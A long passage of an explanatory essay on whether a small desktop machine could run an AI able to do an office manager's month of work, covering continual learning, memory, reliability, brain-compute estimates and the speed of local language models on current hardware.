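Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of current AI, responded to Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn it up at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

The tasks an ordinary professional could do include following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without made-up facts, writing a legal brief without made-up cases, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. The two technical tasks are building a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing Pulitzer-worthy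 books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

AI has made clear progress on some of these tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the translation task, and its game scores are good evidence of progress on the video-game task. GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The tasks involving films, novels and prizes require judges, who may disagree.

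Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten. The list is a reasonable test of whether AI has the combined talents of many people, but a machine could fail it and still do the office manager's job.

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who revived the phrase "brain in a box", uses a different standard, an AI that could found a company and grow it without human help. Although most adults have never done this, it is a better guide to what today's systems lack, because a founder has to keep learning for years, remember what was promised to whom, avoid ruinous mistakes and decide what to do next without being told. An office manager needs the same four abilities to a lesser degree.

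### Learning that lasts

People get better at a job by doing it. A brain structure called the hippocampus helps record the day's events quickly, and the cortex, which changes more slowly, absorbs what matters over the following weeks, partly during sleep. Practice also builds skills that people may be unable to put into words.

A person can lose one of these two kinds of learning and keep the other. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. He could still talk and reason, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. An LLM with a notebook is nearly the opposite. It can look up what happened on Tuesday, but doing Tuesday's work doesn't make it more skilled on Wednesday, except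 through advice it wrote down for itself.

Such written advice can help a lot. An agent that has worked out the export rule can save a checklist, or a small program that applies the rule, for later sessions to start from. Astra's solvers for maze games were programs of this kind. Written advice works less well for skills that are hard to describe, such as sensing that a supplier is about to ask for more time.

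Continual learning would instead change the model itself after its original training. The obvious method is to train the model's parameters further on new material, but those parameters also hold what the model already knows, so the new training can damage that knowledge. Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. After ordinary further training on new facts, a model's score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent. They then used a model with special memory layers and changed only the small part of those layers most closely tied to the new facts. The score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

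That result makes lasting learning look like a solvable engineering problem, at least for simple facts. Learning from a month in an office is harder, because somebody has to decide which experiences are good lessons. A machine that trained itself on its own uncorrected mistakes would get worse. The owner would also need a way to check each update and undo it.

In the 2026 game results, Astra learned each game faster than most people, even though its parameters never changed. If every job in the month were as self-contained as a game, fast learning within a session might be enough. But it will be less adequate the more a job depends on months of practice with one firm's customers and habits.

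### Memory over weeks

Remembering a particular agreement is an easier problem than acquiring a skill, because an agreement can be written down. People remember the gist of a month and a few details rather than a transcript, and a supplier's name can remind them of a conversation from three weeks earlier without any deliberate search.

The simplest substitute is a long context, which keeps all the earlier text available to the model as it writes. OpenAI's game experiment allowed 175,000 tokens. At 500 tokens a page, the 200-page export rule alone would take up 100,000. The company notes that a model performs slightly worse when its context is nearly full, so adding text can reduce performance even when there is room for it.

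A harness can instead use retrieval, which means searching its saved notes and the old documents and giving the model the best matches. Search is good at finding a contract by its number, but weaker when nothing in the new document resembles the old one. Suppose the office agreed in the first week to forgive a supplier's late delivery in return for a lower price. If the note mentions only the delivery, a search about the price in the fourth week might miss it, and the machine would reopen a settled dispute.

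Compaction avoids the search by carrying a condensed record forward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both did much better with it, so poor scores in older tests of long tasks may partly reflect bad harnesses rather than limits in the models themselves. But every round of condensing discards something, and a month of work would need many rounds. For an office, the safest design is probably to keep every original document and have the model reread them when its summary seems unreliable, though the model would still have to detect when that is the case.

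### Reliability

Even small error rates add up. If the office has 200 separate jobs in a month and the machine gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a month without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. Human office managers make mistakes too, but they stay useful because they notice many of their own errors, ask a colleague when unsure, and take more care over a payment than a lunch order.

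Developers have agents test their work, try again after a failure, or pass the result to a second model for review. How much a retry helps depends on why the first attempt failed. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help only with the mixed third, and only if there is a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may also miss the same mistakes.

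How well agents score also depends on how their work is graded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A program can pass every test and still be code no one wants to maintain, and a cash-flow forecast can add up correctly even though it includes payments from a customer who has stopped paying.

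### Initiative

A good office manager notices that two prices don't match without being asked, and decides that the mismatch matters more than tidying the files. A harness can get an AI system to do some of this through a schedule and standing instructions, such as comparing every new contract with past purchases, but the owner then has to foresee what is worth looking for.

OpenAI's researchers now work with agents. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

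In its November update, METR tested this kind of judgement directly by having models design new AI evaluations for its own research. Staff scored the designs, and none was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks like these, so they are weak evidence about how fast the gap is closing, but models have improved. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

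Designing a useful evaluation is specialist work, and many capable adults would fail at it too. Work in the office requires more ordinary judgment. When the export rule arrives, somebody has to realise that an order already on the loading dock may now be illegal to ship, and stop the truck before finishing the summary they were asked to write.

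## How much computing does human-level reasoning need?

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops draw under heavy load. It can do the office manager's month of work, and it would fit in the shoebox. The laws of physics therefore allow a small, cool machine that reasons as well as a person.

The brain doesn't show that anyone can make such a machine out of chips. Its synapses store and process information in the same place, while an ordinary computer must move data between its memory and its processor. No one knows what algorithm the brain runs, either. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that dozens of theories describe what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. Even the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is hard to copy. Scientists have had a map of its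 connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

The brain is more useful for estimating how much computing power would be enough, given the right software. The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when there is only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

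### Counting synapses and spikes

The usual measure of a computer's speed in this debate is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that can have decimal places.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage rises far enough, that neuron fires too. In the simplest model, a computer does one addition each time a spike crosses a synapse.

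Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three numbers:

computing = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike.

The low and high rows below are his. The middle row takes a value near the middle of each range.

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | about 10¹⁵ |
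| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The spike rates are much lower than the 100 per second that several older estimates used as the average. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but each spike takes a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The allowance of up to 100 operations per spike covers details that a single addition leaves out. One is how a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, for which one engineer allowed 40 operations. Another is how learning changes the strength of synapses.

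A program would also have to work out when each neuron fires. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 operations per neuron for each millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents in a neuron, need about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith suspects that these equations are more detailed than necessary, so he keeps the overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

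These figures depend heavily on the assumption that an idle synapse needs no computation. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

The estimate could also be much too high, because counting parts is a poor way to measure the computing power of a machine that nobody understands. Carlsmith applies the same method to the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the method overestimates by a factor of 200,000. Counting neurons may also overestimate, since many of them seem to carry the same information. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity can vary in only about ten independent ways.

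### Tissue, energy and communication

Another method is to find a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, did this in the 1980s with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. From his work on robot vision, he reckoned that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results down about a million nerve fibres, and he allowed ten detections a second for each:

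10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is up to 100,000 times heavier than the retina, which gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Newer models of the retina give far higher figures. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send in response to natural images. Running either of two such networks for a whole retina would take roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. But these networks reproduce the signals of individual cells, which may take much more computing than performing the retina's functions, and Moravec was estimating only the latter. Moravec also left out some of the retina's functions, such as anticipating motion and signaling when something expected fails to appear.

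Estimates based on the visual cortex have a similar problem. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If that were a thousandth of the brain's work, the whole brain would need 10¹³ FLOP/s; if it were a millionth, the figure would be 10¹⁶. Nobody knows the right fraction, because the visual cortex also tracks movement, fills in gaps and responds to what the animal is doing. Carlsmith treats these comparisons only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

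The brain's energy use limits how much computing it can do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The researcher Anders Sandberg, who assumed less than half as much energy per operation, put the limit at 1.6 × 10²².

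The true figure is probably far below this ceiling, because the brain uses most of its energy for things other than computing. A nerve fibre, for example, uses energy along its whole length just to carry a spike from one place to another.

The last method compares communication in brains and computers. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross each second, and compared this with how many network connections a computer can follow in the same time. In the few computers it examined, this ability rose in proportion to their FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is little reason to expect the same ratio, since a brain uses far more of its material for wiring than a chip does. Carlsmith reports the figure but has not checked it.

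### The case for much more, and for less

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from single neurons. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. For 100 billion neurons that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the middle estimate. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

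This doesn't show that the brain makes use of all that complexity. A hurricane can be hard for a supercomputer to predict even though it can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team also expected that someone could find a smaller network. They proposed a good test of their idea, which is to try to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn to do this, the low estimates would be much harder to defend.

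Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a lower figure. He starts from the same synapse count but prefers the low end of nearly every range. He takes 10¹⁴ synapses, because many neurons have fewer connections than the large cells researchers usually study, and allows one operation per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could do the same work with perhaps a hundredth of that, though he admits he doesn't justify this number.

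He illustrates the saving with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. But 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could run its games with small flaws that hardly mattered to players. Simulating neurons may be like the perfect version, using most of the computing power on details that thinking doesn't need.

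Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate is for a few years after somebody discovers how to build such an AI. He expects that discovery to require important new ideas, so the estimate isn't about running today's models on such a PC.

### Comparing a brain with a desktop machine

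The gaming PC that Byrnes had in mind uses an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, almost his upper limit. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be precise enough for a synapse.

The DGX Spark, a newer desktop AI computer from Nvidia, has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it uses eight-bit numbers and skips no operations. That is 25 times the low estimate for the brain, a quarter of the middle one and 1/400 of the high one. Nvidia advertises 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, equal to the middle estimate, but the company counts operations on four-bit numbers and includes those the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero.

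A chip also reaches its peak speed only on work that suits it. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who criticised a draft of the essay, accepts that about 10¹⁴ spikes a second cross the brain's synapses but says that a graphics card would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to simulate this activity. Graphics cards are fast at multiplying large grids of numbers with few zeros, but a grid of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates that the card would have to process ten times as many synapses as the brain has, 100 times a second.

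His other objection concerns memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. The card would have to fetch about one byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so it would take about 100 of them to reach that rate.

Cannell is probably right about copying the brain's wiring, but a box could use a different design to do the same work. Byrnes compares the parts of the cortex that handle language with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He estimates that the brain uses 3 × 10¹² operations for about a third of a second of thought, and that GPT-3 uses a tenth as many for a comparable step. By Cannell's figures, the two are roughly equal. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3 was well below human level at reasoning. Still, by either estimate, a language model that runs on ordinary chips doesn't need vastly more arithmetic than the brain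 does for language.

### How much memory?

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. One team of neuroscientists estimated that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, though other estimates go down to a single bit or less. For 10¹⁴ synapses,

10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 terabytes.

That is more than 100 times the 512 gigabytes of memory in the largest Mac Studio. At one bit per synapse, the total is still 12.5 terabytes, about 24 times what that machine holds in memory.

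A copy of the wiring would need even more memory, because the program would have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Just identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing all its synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every step.

But a box needs to hold only what a person knows, which may be far less than the synapses could hold. Byrnes first estimated this at about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores material that a language model also contains, such as grammar, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guessed that it held 100 times as much of this material as any person. That gives one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, or ten for all of it. As a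 check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The books alone might take up 3 gigabytes as compressed text, and Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. That exceeds the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, so some of the knowledge would have to be stored in the PC's slower main memory, but a large desktop machine could easily hold all of it.

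On these figures, the brain uses more than 100 synapses for every bit of knowledge it stores. One likely reason is repetition. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, while an artificial network can use the same few numbers for the entire picture. Synapses also do the calculating, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

The comparison with GPT-3 is the weakest step. As one commenter objected, it assumes that a language model from that time already contained everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Today's far more capable models are better evidence, since anyone can measure the size of an open one.

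Reading the memory also takes time. At 10¹² bytes a second, a card could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times a second. Byrnes doubts that a mind has to read all its knowledge that often. People sometimes need a hint before they recall an old drawing that resembles the painting in front of them, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them.

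### Running and learning

These speeds are for running a mind that has already learned its skills. Learning them requires separate computation. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations between birth and age 20.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, half as many as estimated for a brain, but GPT-3 was nowhere near half as capable as an office manager. Later models have used much more computing. A brain therefore seems to learn more from each operation than a language model does, unless the estimate of the brain's speed is too low. Evolution also gives the brain a head start, but not much data, because the human genome can hold no more than about a gigabyte.

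Compared with a year of running, training takes far more computing for AI than for the brain. A brain does about 20 times as much computing in growing from a newborn into a competent engineer of 20 as it does in the engineer's next year of work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio could be several hundred million. If so, the data centre that trained a human-level model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, and one copy might need only a small machine. Byrnes expects future algorithms to be much closer to the brain's ratio, and thinks training could even fit on one graphics card.

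A box that kept learning in the office would need more computing power and perhaps more memory. The usual training method runs the network forwards to get an answer and then backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. As for memory, Byrnes suggests that spare capacity lets a brain keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, most of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. A compressed model might do excellent work when bought but have little spare capacity for learning.

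### From brain estimates to dates

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in her 2020 report on "biological anchors." She estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra began with an AI that needed roughly as much computing to run as a brain does, then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train. The smallest anchor was a human lifetime of learning, which comes to 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). The largest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations.

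Most of her other anchors fell between these and drew on experience with neural networks, which need more examples as they get larger. The amount of computing also depends on how long each example lasts. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but when a model is learning to run a business, the results of a decision might take months to appear.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, which gave a probability for each year. Her median date was around 2050.

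The wait depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose training would take 10³⁰ operations with today's methods, and the largest affordable project can provide 10²⁶. Closing that 10,000-fold gap takes a little over 13 doublings. That would take about 13 years if chips, algorithms and budgets together double developers' effective computing every year, and less than seven if they double it every six months.

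The forecast now looks much too late. In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and in March 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. Her assumptions about chips and spending have held up fairly well. Her biggest error was assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result only every two to three years. The main measurement then available was for programs that classify images. The computing needed to train them had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half about every 15 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. In later measurements for language models, the computing needed halved about every eight months. Over five years, that rate reduces it to less than a hundredth, compared with a quarter if it halves every 30 months.

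Changing other assumptions could also produce an earlier date. Cotra changed several in her 2022 revision, which she attributed mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. A reasonable forecaster could therefore have used the same method in 2020 and reached a much earlier date.

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is misguided because brains and computers use their resources very differently. In 2021 he mockingly asked whether AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. His objection is stronger against the predicted dates than against the claim that a small machine is possible. The brain can show that some amount of computing is enough, but not how much the first successful design will use or when anyone will find it.

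Language models have since allowed a more direct comparison. A typical model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 20 tokens a second needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is below even the low estimate for the brain, although such a model doesn't keep learning as a brain does.

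## What can a single machine run today?

When a desktop computer runs a language model, memory is usually the limit, because each token takes relatively little arithmetic. The computer has to hold all of the model's parameters in memory and, for an ordinary model, read nearly all of them again for each token it generates. Two short calculations therefore predict most of what a given machine can run.

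### Size and speed

Whether a model fits depends on its size:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for the context.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each.

The working memory holds intermediate results for every token the model has read, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a user loaded a four-bit version onto a DGX Spark and found room left for about 2.56 million tokens. That is roughly 35 kilobytes a token, or 3.5 gigabytes for the 100,000 tokens of the export rule, though other models can need much more.

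For a single user, the limit on writing speed is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The DGX Spark can read 273 gigabytes a second from its memory, so at 13.5 gigabytes per token it could generate at most about 20 tokens a second. Apple's M5 Ultra chip can read 1.2 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 89.

Measured speeds are lower. StorageReview, a hardware-testing lab, ran the four-bit model on several small machines, and Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares the results. The figure for the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, comes from *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the download page for another four-bit version.

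| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit for 13.5 GB | Limit for 17 GB | Measured tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell desktop with the DGX Spark's chip | 273 | 20 | 16 | 11.0 |
| Corsair desktop with an Intel graphics card | 608 | 45 | 36 | 19.8 |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 1,800 | 133 | 106 | 80.6 |

The 17-gigabyte column reflects the approximate size of a real four-bit file, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The file takes up more than four bits per parameter, partly because it includes data for decoding the compressed numbers and partly because developers keep the parts of the network that rounding damages most at higher precision.

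The rest of the shortfall comes from the hardware and software. No chip constantly reads its memory at full speed, and the machine also has to read the model's working memory and do the calculations. The Dell machine reached 69 per cent of its corrected limit. Dell's *No Cloud Required* reports 2.7 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model at eight bits, which is also 69 per cent of what the bandwidth allows. The other two machines in the table reached 55 and 76 per cent. A buyer who divides bandwidth by file size should therefore expect between half and three quarters of the speed this gives.

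Bandwidth also explains most of the gain from one generation of Mac to the next. *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton, 2026) found that the M5 Ultra, which has about 50 per cent more bandwidth than the M3 Ultra, ran Qwen 3.8 27B 42 per cent faster. The test used a 36-gigabyte version of the model, for which the M5 Ultra's limit is about 33 tokens a second rather than 89.

If a model writes 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps before it answers, the Dell desktop takes more than seven minutes to produce them, while the RTX 5090 takes about one. Dell points out that 15 to 25 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but this comparison makes a slow machine sound better than it is because it leaves out that wait. On Nvidia's forum, one user wrote that most people would find the 27-billion-parameter model "painfully slow" on a DGX Spark for conversation or programming. Speed would matter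 less for a job that can run overnight.

### Reading a long document

A model reads much faster than it writes. When writing, it must finish each token before starting the next, so every token takes a full pass through its parameters. When reading, it already has the whole text, so one pass can process hundreds or thousands of tokens. Computing power therefore limits the reading stage, as Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*.

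On the DGX Spark, the forum user's model read about 870 tokens a second and wrote about 20. At that rate, reading the export rule would take nearly two minutes. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b on a Mac with the M5 Max, a smaller chip than the Ultra. The Mac read about 2,500 tokens a second, which would cut the wait to 40 seconds. An RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, read twice as fast as the Mac. All these speeds were measured on shorter texts and would fall somewhat on one as long as the rule.

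Agents read a lot, including files, tool results and earlier notes. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests local machines by replaying recorded agent work, most of which is reading. A machine with fast memory but a weak processor could therefore do well in a chat and still be slow at the office manager's job.

A long context also slows text generation, because the model has to read more working memory for every token. The M5 Max generated 88 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and 65 with 32,000.

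### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization, or storing parameters with fewer bits, saves memory and speeds up writing by the same factor. A program divides the parameters into small groups, picks a scale for each group, and rounds each parameter to the nearest available level. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the levels in a group are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.2. The scales also take up memory. If 16 parameters share an eight-bit scale, each parameter takes up 4.5 bits, and 27 billion take up 15.2 gigabytes.

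Careful rounding does little harm on simple tests. The forum user's version kept the most sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits, which brought the file to 20.8 gigabytes. It scored 82.92 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, compared with 83.49 for the original. But each question needs only one answer, so MMLU can't measure how much the extra errors would add up over a long job.

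Heavier rounding does more damage. Another user on the forum complained about versions of a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to fit on one DGX Spark. The user called them "lobotomized" and said they made things up, even though the posts promoting them quoted good benchmark scores. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to be wary of any claim that a very large model "runs" on a small machine. Anyone making such a claim should state how many bits per weight remain.

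### Using part of the model at a time

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks only the best few to use. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion of them for any one token. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 61 gigabytes, but the machine reads only about 5 gigabytes per token. The DGX Spark can therefore generate at most 55 tokens a second, compared with 4.5 for a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token.

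In Lawton's tests, the M5 Ultra generated 114 tokens a second with Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters in a 109-gigabyte file. The chip could generate only 11 tokens a second if it had to read the whole file for each one.

A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. The design therefore suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as most of the small desktops now on sale.

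A mixture-of-experts model is usually weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, and sometimes weaker than a smaller dense one. *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti*, by the programmer njannasch, compares the two kinds on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The mixture-of-experts model had 35 billion parameters and wrote 98 tokens a second. The dense model had 27 billion and wrote 31, but it scored higher on every coding benchmark. Some people on Nvidia's forum use both kinds. They use the dense model to plan and check the work and the faster one to write the code.

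### Guessing several tokens ahead

The speed limit assumes that a model reads its parameters once for every token it writes. Multi-token prediction can produce several tokens per read. An extra part of the model, or a small separate "drafter", guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a text, and keeps only those before the first one that differs from what it would have written itself.

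If each guess is right with probability *p*, and the drafter makes *k* guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *p*).

With three guesses that are each right 70 per cent of the time, a pass produces about 2.5 tokens on average. Results on the DGX Spark are consistent with such a gain. A 20.8-gigabyte file should limit the machine to 13 tokens a second, but the forum user got 17 to 22 with three guesses per pass.

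The method produces the same text as the main model would alone, but it takes extra memory and arithmetic. It speeds up predictable text, such as program code, more than unusual prose. On the RTX 5090, a 1.41-gigabyte drafter raised the speed of Qwen 3.8 27B from about 81 tokens a second to 156. But njannasch found that multi-token prediction made the mixture-of-experts model 47 per cent faster and the dense one 42 per cent slower, on the same card. A buyer can't count on the gain without testing the exact combination of model, software and machine.

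Working on several jobs at once also produces more tokens from each pass through the parameters. When the Dell desktop handled eight requests at a time, its total output rose from 11 tokens a second to 35, though each request advanced at only about 4.4. An office could have agents check a contract, update the forecast and sort the post at the same time, but this wouldn't help with a single urgent problem.

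### What is on sale

The table lists some machines for sale or announced in late 2026. The last column assumes 4.5 bits per parameter, with a fifth of the memory left free for the context and other software.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | US price | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $3,500 | 180 billion |
| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $7,901 | 180 billion |
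| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,799 | 270 billion |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $10,799 | 360 billion |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $22,299 | 730 billion |
| Nvidia DGX Station for Windows | 748 GB | Varies | About $100,000 | 1,060 billion |

All of these reach the workstation grade of standalone.

The GB10 is the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, which is nearly identical to the Dell machine. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found six machines with 128 gigabytes of memory on makers' US websites. The GMKtec was the cheapest and the Dell the most expensive. The two have almost the same memory bandwidth, so the Dell's higher price buys a faster processor and Nvidia's software but not much faster text generation.

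Apple (2026) gives the M5 Ultra's bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes a second, more than four times that of the GB10. The Mac Studio is 7.7 inches square and 3.7 inches high, so it would fit on a desk as easily as the engineering firm's shoebox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, the owner can't add memory later, so the firm will need another machine if next year's best open model is too large for this one.

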